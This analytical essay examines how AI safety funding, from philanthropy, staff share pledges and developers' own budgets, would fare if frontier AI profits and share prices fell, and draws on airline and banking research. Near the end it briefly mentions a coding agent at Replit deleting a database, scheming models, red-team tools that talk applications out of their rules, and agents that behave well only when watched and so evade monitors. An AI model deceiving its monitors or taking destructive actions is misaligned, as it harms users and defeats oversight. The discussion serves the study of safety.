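Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic says the fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people, or help workers whom AI displaces. Its examples don't include safety research, because Anthropic regards that as the company's own work.

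About half of the staff have joined a programme in which the company matches their gifts of shares, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, the pledges were worth $23 billion and the matching shares $53 billion. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the price of the public sale. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. In January, when Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, 80% of the seven fortunes came to roughly $21 billion. Transformer's estimate in March was $37.8 billion. An 80% fall from $112 billion would leave about $22 billion,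 close to the pledge's value ten months earlier.

The fund, the staff pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion. The fund can grow faster than the share price, because the board may add another 2% of the company to it whenever the company's value rises by half. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the 2%, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to nearly $148 billion.

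Some of the groups that most need money will refuse it from AI companies and their executives. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and it has turned down money to protect its impartiality. A tester that accepted a large donation of Anthropic shares would have a reason to want Anthropic to do well. Independent testers may therefore keep depending on donors such as Moskovitz, who gave up a personal stake, even if tens of billions of dollars reach the rest of the field.

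### The FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost one large funder suddenly, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. FTX's charitable arm had launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund said it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, which is about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. By September it had promised around $160 million to various causes. Roughly $32 million of its grants were for AI safety.

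FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its customers could not get their deposits back. The managers of the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had made plans around that money. The larger loss was the hundreds of millions of dollars that people had expected in later years but that the fund had not yet promised to any particular group.

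Recipients who had already been paid had a different problem, because the money might belong to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding, and Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* says that other funders partly filled the gap. They were not in a strong position to do so, because the field's main donor also became much poorer in 2022, when shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost more than 60% of their value.

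An AI crash would differ from 2022 because recipients would not face clawbacks. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, told Transformer that no one could claw back donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. But recipients would still lose the grants they were expecting, as they did in 2022.

FTX also owned about 8% of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 to repay creditors, for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion, a tenth of that stake would be worth $12 billion. Foundations have reason to keep a few years of grants in cash, so that they can wait for prices to recover instead of having to sell.

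### If AI company shares fell by 80%

The table allows an estimate of how much safety money an AI crash would put at risk. The estimate covers only the thirteen philanthropic funders and their $1,852 million for 2026, because the other rows have no usable totals. It assumes each funder cuts its budget in proportion to the fall in the wealth behind it.

- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million rests entirely on AI shares.
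- Astralis and GTR, a fund set up by a German technology investor, expect to give $110 million between them. The calculation treats none of it as resting on AI shares, which may be slightly too low.
- The other $1,492 million rests on AI shares to some degree *s*, which the funders have not disclosed.

The loss in millions of dollars is then 0.8 × (250 + 1,492 × *s*).

Coefficient Giving dominates the last group, so its donors are the best guide to *s*. If Moskovitz and Tuna have $10 billion apart from the Anthropic shares they gave away, and those shares still support their grants, a 0.1% stake in Anthropic, worth $1.5 billion, would make *s* 13%. A 0.3% stake, worth $4.5 billion, would make it 31%. If Meta, which trains its own large models, also counts as an AI company, *s* could be 80% or more.

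| Share of the mixed funders' money that rests on AI shares (*s*) | Total resting on AI shares | Loss if AI shares fall 80% | Loss as a share of the $1,852m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $399m | $319m | 17% |
| 30% | $698m | $558m | 30% |
| 80% | $1,444m | $1,155m | 62% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable, because Meta makes its money from advertising and its value would probably not fall by 80% along with that of the AI developers. In that row, about 38% of philanthropic safety money depends on AI shares. The second premise is therefore wrong about most of this money in 2026, though losing 30% of it would still mean losing about as much as the same funders gave in all of 2025.

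Each ten-point change in *s* changes the loss by about six points. If AI shares fell by 50% instead of 80%, the middle estimate would drop from 30% to 19%. It would also be 19% if the OpenAI Foundation drew on its large reserves to maintain its grants.

In-house spending could change the answer more than any of these. If developers together spend $1 billion a year on safety and cut it by 20% in a crash, the loss across both kinds of money would be 27%. If they spend $3 billion and cut it by 80%, the loss would be 61%. The percentage cut matters more than the size of the budget, and it depends on how much of the work a struggling company would still need to sell its product.

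Safety funding will probably become more exposed to AI share prices in 2027, when Anthropic's staff can start giving away their shares. If 1% of the $144 billion promised through the fund, the staff and the match went to safety work each year, it would add $1.44 billion to the annual total. About 65% of this far larger budget would depend on the value of AI shares, so an 80% fall in their price would remove 52% of it.

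## How frontier AI profits could disappear

The third premise of the argument is that AI shares could fall by 80%, which would mean that investors had given up on most of the profit they expect from the industry. The accounts that became public in 2026 show how much developers have to lose, most of it profit they have not yet made.

### What developers earn

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) gives about the same figure. Annualised revenue is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue over the past year is much lower.

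OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts cover different periods. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported OpenAI's audited 2025 results from leaked documents. Anthropic had to publish its results before it sold shares in November.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1bn | $33.2bn |
| Operating costs | $34.0bn | $34.5bn |
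| Operating loss | $20.9bn | $1.3bn |
| Gross margin | About 43% | About 85% (first half only) |
| Planned spending on computing and infrastructure | About $600bn by 2030 | $895bn by 2045 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mostly the cost of running their models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. A year earlier it had spent about $1 billion to earn $1.2 billion. The cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents.

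OpenAI's margin is an estimate. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion towards the cost of serving its customers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of that cost at 81%, so the total was about $7.5 billion. The comparison may make Anthropic look better than it should, because OpenAI's figure is a year older and many of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay nothing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) adds that Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces at the full price, including the cloud company's cut.

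OpenAI and Anthropic both earn far more from a model than it costs to run, then spend the difference on building the next one. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its entire revenue. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion in total on computing in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sacra, and at least $6.5 billion of that went to something other than serving customers.

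Excluding share-based pay and charitable gifts, Anthropic's profit margin in the third quarter was 15%, not the 11% that early reports suggested (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Including those items, the company lost $567 million.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its AI models together with search advertising and cloud computing in its accounts. It made a profit of $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion in its last financial year, according to Fortune (2026). That profit would cover Anthropic's operating costs for almost three years.

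After paying for research, OpenAI and Anthropic currently earn little or no rent, so their valuations depend on future rent. An investor who wants a 10% return and values Anthropic at $1.5 trillion is counting on the equivalent of $150 billion a year forever, which is more than Alphabet earns. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $10 billion, annualized.

### Four cases

The expected rent could fail to arrive in four ways, and each leaves the money in different hands.

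| Case | What happens | Who would still hold money |
|---|---|---|
| A: competition | Prices fall until they cover only the full cost of AI, including training and the return investors need | Users, who keep the savings, and companies with other profitable businesses |
| B: rents move | Customers still pay well above the full cost of AI, but other companies in the supply chain collect the difference | Chipmakers, cloud companies or application makers |
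| C: collapse | Investors stop advancing money, revenue does not cover the bills, and developers fail, merge or shrink | Companies with other profits, and developers or donors that kept cash |
| D: state control | A government takes over developers, or a law or contract limits what their investors can earn | The state, or users if the limit lowers prices |

One case can lead to another. For example, a price war could ruin several developers, and a government might then take over whichever one its army relied on.

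### Case A: competition drives prices to cost

Two developers with equally good models and spare computing power can each win customers by undercutting the other, until the price falls to the cost of running the model. Neither can pay for training at that price. If Anthropic had charged only its serving costs in the first half of 2026, its revenue would have been $2.4 billion, and it would still have owed at least $6.5 billion for other computing. Investors would soon stop paying for new models, which is Case C. Case A can last only if prices settle high enough to also cover training and an ordinary return.

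Falling prices alone do not show that profits are disappearing. *Beyond the AI hype*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, cites an OpenAI employee's estimate that model prices fell by 99% in 18 months, which means they halved about every 11 or 12 weeks. But a developer whose costs fall just as fast loses nothing, and customers tend to move to newer and more expensive models. Profits depend on the gap between price and cost, which widened greatly at Anthropic between 2025 and 2026.

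A frontier AI developer's profits depend on staying ahead of its rivals. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion to train a model, then earns $1.5 billion a month above running costs until rivals catch up and nothing above those costs afterward. It needs a four-month lead to recover the $6 billion. A six-month lead would bring a $3 billion profit, and a three-month lead would bring a $1.5 billion loss.

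Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one reason leads end. Any cloud company can offer the same open-weight model, so the price stays close to the cost of hosting it. A frontier developer can't charge much more for a task that such a model does equally well. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks lasts 6 to 12 months. A lead of that length would still be profitable in the example above.

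Distillation could shrink the lead of the company with the strongest model. A rival buys large numbers of that model's answers and trains its own model on them, which spares it some of the research. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. A company that only copies answers will probably struggle to overtake the model it copies, so distillation seems more likely to shrink the lead than to end it.

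Anthropic's third quarter showed some sign of Case A. Price cuts on new models and discounts to customers lowered its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, Nolan reports, and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. If customers had used the models as much at the old prices, the margin would have been about 18%, so the cuts could explain most of the fall. However, Anthropic mainly blames the cost of computing, and lower prices probably attracted some of the extra use.

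Another reason to take competition seriously, according to Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic's models did worse in practical use than those of OpenAI and other developers for part of that quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47%. A market in which a developer can fall behind and grow that fast is a long way from Case A.

### Case B: the rents move to other companies

A developer that can't do without one supplier may have to give that supplier much of what it earns. AI developers depend on Nvidia's chips and on a few cloud companies that own the data centres. Fortune reports that Nvidia made a profit of $120.1 billion in its last financial year, about 56% of its $215.9 billion revenue. In November 2026 it reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, again about 56% of revenue. Few businesses need margins that high to keep going, so a large part of this profit must be economic rent.

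According to DoNews, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about $1.30 for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of that was profit for Microsoft after the cost of chips and electricity.

Anthropic's most recent loss also came partly from the high prices its suppliers charged. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of computing power on short contracts at significantly higher prices than under its long-term deals, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). One would expect such prices if computing power were scarce and its owners could set the price.

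Cloud companies also sit between Anthropic and its customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Application makers could also gain, since those that build on several models can threaten to switch. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. But AI developers sell applications too, and Brookhart and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with much of the company's success in 2026.

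Part of Case B has already happened, because suppliers earn large rents while developers earn hardly any. Developers are trying to change this. Anthropic is replacing short contracts with cheaper long-term capacity and has begun to buy some of its own chips. Its 85% gross margin means that most of what customers pay to use a finished model does not go to suppliers. Suppliers earn their rents from Anthropic mostly through its spending on the next model, which it could reduce.

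If Case B became permanent, the industry as a whole would still have plenty of money. Microsoft and Alphabet each earn more than $130 billion a year. Alphabet's gains as a cloud company would offset its losses as a developer, so Google's safety teams are probably better protected against this case than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### Case C: investment collapses

Developers sign contracts for computing power years before they know how much they will sell. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its $630 billion in infrastructure agreements. But most of its customers can leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, the company's costs would hardly drop, and it would have to raise money when investors were least willing to provide it.

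Anthropic has a cushion of about $225 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion more.

The payment dates give a rough idea of how long Anthropic's reserves would last. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing by September 2027 and another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year after the first year. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it would have $50 billion a year for computing after about $18 billion of other cash costs, and its reserves would cover the shortfall until late 2030. If revenue halved, the reserves would last until the middle of 2029. These estimates assume that payments are spread evenly and that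 Anthropic buys no computing beyond what it has already ordered.

Anthropic's share price could therefore collapse years before the company ran out of money, and the collapse would hurt donors well before it hurt the safety teams. But a company that expected to run out of money in 2029 would start cutting spending long before then.

OpenAI looks more exposed, although its figures are older. It spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025 and ended the year with about $25 billion in cash. It has since raised $122 billion, about six times its 2025 operating loss. Brookhart and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI has delayed its own share sale until 2027, which would leave it dependent on private investors for longer.

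Debt could spread the damage. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI is adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because the same companies are often suppliers, investors and customers. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and those companies would lose sales if Anthropic failed. They would still have their other businesses, so Case C would leave them poorer but able to pay for things.

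Investors do not seem to expect any of this. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares sold at $83 and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Two trading days later they closed at about $87. Investors are willing to fund AI but are much less sure what its future profits are worth.

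### Case D: the state takes over or caps returns

Governments can remove rent by regulating prices or taxing profits above a set level. They can also take shares in a company or seize it, most likely because they consider its models vital to national security. In each case, AI might remain as profitable as ever, but shareholders would no longer have a right to the profit.

Little in 2025 and 2026 points to a full government takeover of an AI developer. Some state ownership in the AI supply chain is plausible, since the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Anthropic warned investors about its legal fight with the Department of War, but the department is one customer, and losing it would not mean losing control of the company.

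Voluntary profit caps have become weaker. OpenAI used to limit how much its investors could earn but dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. This duty may lead the company to give up some profit, but it doesn't set a maximum.

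Case D is hard to plan for because the state could do anything with the money. It might spend a share of the profits on safety research or use all of them to cut taxes. A price cap would give the state no extra money, since the savings would go to users.

### Why rents could grow instead

The opposite view is that a few developers will earn more than any company has before. Training costs the same however many people use the model. If two developers each spend $6 billion on training, and one has 60 million customers and the other 20 million, the first spends $100 per customer and the second $300. The larger developer can charge less than the smaller one and still make a profit, then spend more on its next model. This kind of competition tends to leave very few firms.

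Scarce computing power would have a similar effect. A newcomer needs chips and data centres that the leading companies have already reserved for years ahead, and an equally good model is no threat if its owner can't run it for many customers. These contracts could ruin a developer in Case C, but they would protect it if demand kept growing.

Customers may also stay after a rival catches up. PitchBook argues that switching costs last longer than a benchmark lead, and that open-weight models close the gap in test scores without replacing the work a company has done to fit a model into its systems. Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending over $100,000 a year by the time it filed, up from 950 in September 2025. But most of them are free to leave. At the end of June, its customers were contractually committed to spending about $10.8 billion more, or roughly eight weeks of sales at the third-quarter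 rate. Anthropic offers discounts to customers that commit to a minimum spend for several years, which suggests it doesn't consider them locked in yet.

AI-driven research could matter more than any of these. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI do the work of improving AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The first developer to do this might improve its models faster than anyone could copy them, so its lead would grow. But if several developers did it within a few months of each other, each could catch up with the others more quickly and the rents would shrink. The outcome depends on how far apart they are, and on whether the leader sells its best models to the public, where rivals can learn from them.

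Even in the strongest case for lasting rents, some current developers could lose theirs. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. If one company took most of the market, the others would lose their rents much as they would in Case A, and safety work would depend on the winner's choices.

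### Telling the cases apart early

Share prices would react first, but they would fall in all four cases, so they would not show the cause. Revenue per dollar spent on computing is more informative. Anthropic's was less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. A further fall could mean lower prices, more expensive computing or idle capacity, and telling which would require other figures.

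- If customers use more AI while gross margins fall at several developers at once, competition is the likely cause. In Case A, open-weight models would also take over work that companies now pay frontier developers to do.
- If rental prices for chips rise and Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit while developers' margins shrink, the rents are moving to suppliers.
- If chip rental prices fall because data centres stand idle, or developers ask suppliers to postpone payments, investment is probably about to collapse.
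- State control would show in laws and contracts before it showed in sales, for example if a government demanded shares or a profit limit in return for its business.

Slowing revenue growth would be the clearest warning of Case C. Computing cost Anthropic about 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. At that share, paying $116 billion a year for computing would require about $200 billion a year in revenue, three times the present rate. Reaching that by the autumn of 2028 would take growth of about 15% a quarter. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, well above the required rate but down from 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is already close to its limit.

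## What safety work a developer without profits would still buy

A developer that earns no rent still covers its costs and pays its investors an ordinary return, so it keeps buying safety work that pays for itself. Suppose two safety measures each cost $10 million a year. Better protection against data leaks keeps customers who bring in $15 million. Research on a danger to the general public saves the developer $4 million and spares everyone else $30 million of harm. Without rent, the developer can afford the leak protection but not the research, which loses it $6 million a year. A developer that cannot pay its bills, as in a collapse of investment, may cut even the leak protection if it would run out of cash before the benefit arrived.

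The first premise of the argument, that much safety work is a public good, is therefore truer of some work than of other work.

### Who gains, and who would pay

| Safety work | Who gains | Would customers pay? | What a developer without rent would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a product reliable and hard to misuse | Mostly the developer and its customers | Yes, to prevent failures that hurt them | Keep most of it |
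| Testing its own models | The developer, its customers and the public | Indirectly, if they insist on tests before buying | Keep what customers and the law require |
| General alignment methods | Every developer that copies them, and the public | Only while rivals lack them | Keep what improves its next model |
| Shared tests, tools and incident reports | The whole industry and the public | Rarely | Keep what helps to sell its products |

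Customers already pay for reliability. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks a company's AI applications to find weaknesses, such as ways to talk an application out of its rules or get it to reveal private data. OpenAI planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools, though some may have used only the free version. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*, Promptfoo had raised $23 million and had a little over 20 employees.

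Customers are less willing to pay for protection against misuse that would harm other people. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot from leaking account details, but it has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help make a weapon, and it may dislike the refusals if they interfere with ordinary work. A developer short of money would keep the safeguards that protect other people mainly because of the law or the fear of a scandal.

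Testing is easier to justify, because a developer can show the results to buyers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), reported in January that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, lists OpenAI and Anthropic models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 whose system cards (the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with their models) include Apollo's tests. A legal duty to test would make this work a normal business expense. But customers see the published result and can't easily tell how thorough the testing was. A thorough search for rare, dangerous behaviour costs more than a quick one and may delay the sale.

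A general alignment method earns its developer extra money only until rivals copy it, so the work is profitable only if copying is slow. A developer without profits might still do such research, since a better model could make it profitable again, but it would have more reason to keep the results secret. Methods meant for much more powerful future systems have hardly any buyers today. When Apollo became a company in 2026, it set up a separate team to build products and said that philanthropy would still pay for part of its research. Resolution, the new alignment organisation, also relies on a donor.

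Companies do support some shared tools. OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's free, open-source software, which makes commercial sense because engineers who learn the free tool may later choose the paid platform. Developers have no such motive to build tests for dangers that no customer worries about. Incident reports are even harder to justify, because publishing failures helps a company's rivals and alarms its customers.

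### Airline profits and accidents

There are too few frontier developers to measure how profits affect their care over safety, but economists have studied the question in airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, or 726 airline-years. The model predicts an airline's accidents from its number of flights and an accident rate that depends on factors including average flight length, experience, foreign flights and whether the airline was based in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high. It also allows for the year, since flying was getting safer. Rose measured profitability by each airline's operating margin from the year before, because an accident reduces profits.

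Among airlines, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was not quite significant at the 5% level. The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which is evidence against the explanation that some managers are good at both profits and safety.

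The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with 14% to 19% fewer accidents, depending on the version of the model. Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines, possibly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, watched them more closely. They may also have found it easier to borrow in a bad year.

Rose also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Small and medium-sized airlines again reported fewer incidents when they were more profitable, but large ones reported more. Rose points out that incident counts are less reliable than accident counts, partly because a safety-conscious airline may report more of its near misses. Voluntary reports about AI would have the same flaw, since an open developer could look more dangerous than a secretive one.

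Competition by itself did not make flying more dangerous. The American government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. The Cato Institute's *Airline Safety Debate* counts an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 after it, though better aircraft probably explain much of the fall. The FAA's safety rules also stayed in force.

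A later study by a researcher named Madsen, described by BYU, covered 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The poorest airlines were therefore apparently not always the least safe, though Madsen and Rose may both be right, because Madsen measured distance from a profit goal and Rose measured the margin itself.

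The airline evidence applies mainly to product reliability and release testing. Maintenance and training protect an airline's own passengers, and rivals can't copy them for free. Airlines don't design their own engines, so their accident records are weak evidence about whether poor companies keep paying for research.

If Rose's main estimate applied to AI, a developer whose margin fell from 15% to zero would have about 16% more accidents, a noticeable increase but far from a collapse in safety. However, OpenAI's operating margin in 2025 was about minus 160%, far outside the range of Rose's data. Frontier developers are large companies, but no agency inspects them as closely as the FAA inspects airlines, so they may behave more like the smaller airlines in Rose's data.

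### What a banking licence is worth

Research on banks looks at what a company stands to lose if it fails. A bank that expects to earn above-normal profits has a valuable licence, or charter, which its owners lose if the bank closes. The American government insured bank deposits for a flat fee, so depositors had little reason to care how a bank used their money. Owners kept the gains from risky loans that paid off, but the insurer bore much of the loss if enough loans failed. The value of the licence still gave owners a reason to be careful.

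*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether competition had weakened banks' reason to avoid risk. The 1988 working paper of the same title used a sample of 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Keeley found that falling licence values were associated with riskier assets and less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

Later tests gave mixed results. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, points out that some findings changed with the period studied, and that the usual measure of a licence's value also includes the value of the government's guarantee. Gan looked for a cleaner test in Texas, where a collapse in oil prices and a change in tax law wrecked the property market in 1986. The crash wiped out the savings banks' current profits, but some still had good prospects, especially those with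 fewer competitors. Savings banks with good prospects tended to become more cautious, while the rest tended to gamble because they had little left to lose.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition "mixed" and showed how competition could make banks safer. A bank with few rivals can charge more for loans. Borrowers who owe more interest then take bigger risks to pay it, so more of them default. Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested this on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets earned higher profits but were more likely to fail. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) replies that lower interest rates also reduce a bank's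 income from the loans that are repaid, which it needs to cover the defaults.

Regulation seems to affect how much safety work a developer without profits would still buy. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003. Valuable licences clearly restrained risk in the early years but had less effect later, even though they were worth more by then. Furlong and Kwan think that higher capital and stricter supervision had partly replaced licences as a restraint on risk.

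Keeley's mechanism applies to AI fairly well, because a company that can't pay for the harm it causes is in much the same position as a bank with insured deposits. For the developer worth $40 billion whose value halves when a rival catches up, a measure that cuts the risk of ruin by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $40 million beforehand and $20 million afterwards. If the measure costs $30 million, the developer stops buying it.

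Gan's result suggests that expected profit matters more than current profit. A developer that loses money today but expects profits later has a reason to be careful. If it lost those prospects, it might release a half-tested model in the hope of regaining the lead. Boyd and de Nicoló's theory is harder to apply to AI developers, since they don't have borrowers. The nearest parallel may be a careful developer's high prices driving customers to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

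All of this research is about how much risk a bank takes with its own business. It doesn't test whether profitable banks pay for work that makes other banks safer, so it can't show that rent leads developers to fund shared research.

### Can companies sell safety?

If customers pay for some safety work, separate companies could sell it. Their income would depend more on how much people use AI than on how much developers earn. A price war might even help them, because cheaper AI would mean more agents to monitor.

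Hobbhahn (2026), in *The case for AGI safety products*, argues for such companies. As the head of Apollo, which now sells software for monitoring coding agents, Hobbhahn has a stake in the answer. The argument covers AI able to do research projects that would take a human expert six months or more, and *The case for AGI safety products* is less confident about systems beyond that. It has four premises:

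1. Some products that customers want also reduce extreme risks.
2. The market for them will be large.
3. The work needs more money, and faster, than donors are likely to provide.
4. Companies that care only about profit will not do it well enough.

The argument that some of the safety work customers want also reduces extreme risks assumes that future AI will resemble today's. It also assumes that engineers can learn something about scheming from everyday problems, such as leaks of private data. Hobbhahn says that anyone who thinks progress on safety mostly depends on a theoretical breakthrough should reject the argument.

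The main objection is that buyers can't judge quality. A company will notice if its monitor fails to stop an agent from deleting a database, as an agent did at the coding company Replit. But if a monitor raises no alarm about deception, the customer can't tell whether there was none or the monitor missed it. Sellers will therefore compete on preventing the failures that customers can see. Hobbhahn expects frequent, visible failures to provide data and quick feedback for work on the rare ones. That seems reasonable for an agent that cheats clumsily, but much less so for one that behaves well whenever it might be watched.

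Hobbhahn compares the market for AI safety work to IT security, which is about 5% to 10% as large as the IT market. The same share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $100 billion would be $5 billion to $10 billion a year, several times what the thirteen philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. Hobbhahn accepts that the safety market could be much smaller, for instance if alignment turns out to be easy.

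Even in a large market, little money might go toward preventing catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be customers. Between 19% and 37% of the spending in this hypothetical market would have to go toward reducing extreme risks just to match the donors' $1.85 billion.

Hobbhahn also guesses that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and that venture investors provide money faster than donors. Luthien, another safety group, gave a similar reason for changing from a nonprofit to a company in 2026, though it also needed to be a company to join a start-up programme. But investors in safety start-ups are betting on AI growth, so their money could disappear in the same crash as the developers' money. Apollo's investors include Macroscopic, which is also one of the thirteen philanthropic funders.

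The last premise is that founders who care about extreme risks will build better products than ordinary companies, but these founders may lose control of the company or change their priorities. Hobbhahn warns that if the incentives don't match, sales will pull a company away from safety. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* describes how OpenAI's nonprofit status, and later its profit cap (since dropped), were meant to keep profit from driving risky decisions.

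Apollo has tried to guard against this by reserving two board seats for independent directors who may put its mission first. The other directors could still outvote them, since independent directors hold one of three seats now and will hold two of six when the board grows. A sale can also change a company's incentives. Promptfoo's customers may want to compare models from several developers, including its buyer, OpenAI.

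Some of this demand is also only forecast. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most promising product, but wrote that nobody had yet confirmed in practice that many companies would buy it or that it would help with more capable systems.

### Where the open-source comparison breaks down

Published alignment methods and shared tests resemble OpenSSL, because anyone can copy them and few of the people who benefit pay to maintain them. Reliability work on one company's product is much less like OpenSSL, because customers pay for it much as they pay for any other feature.

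AI safety research often costs much more than the work OpenSSL needed. One person with an ordinary computer could have found the missing check behind Heartbleed. A safety method may fail on newer models, so researchers have to test it on them, often at great expense, and volunteers couldn't run large experiments on frontier models in their evenings. At the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers charged in 2014, Hobbhahn's $10 million to $100 million would pay for about 20 to 200 people working full time for a year, while Steve Marquess had asked for half a dozen for OpenSSL.

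Some safety research costs less because researchers can study many forms of bad behaviour in small or open-weight models. If competition made computing cheaper, the same grant would buy more experiments. Finding out whether the results still hold for the most capable systems is the expensive part.

A funder that wanted to take over a developer's safety work may need the developer's agreement as well as money, because developers control access to their models. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, but Apollo Research argued in October 2026 that testers need lasting, deep access to a developer's models to check its claims about scheming. A developer that lost its profits could stop paying its own safety team and still refuse to give outsiders that access.

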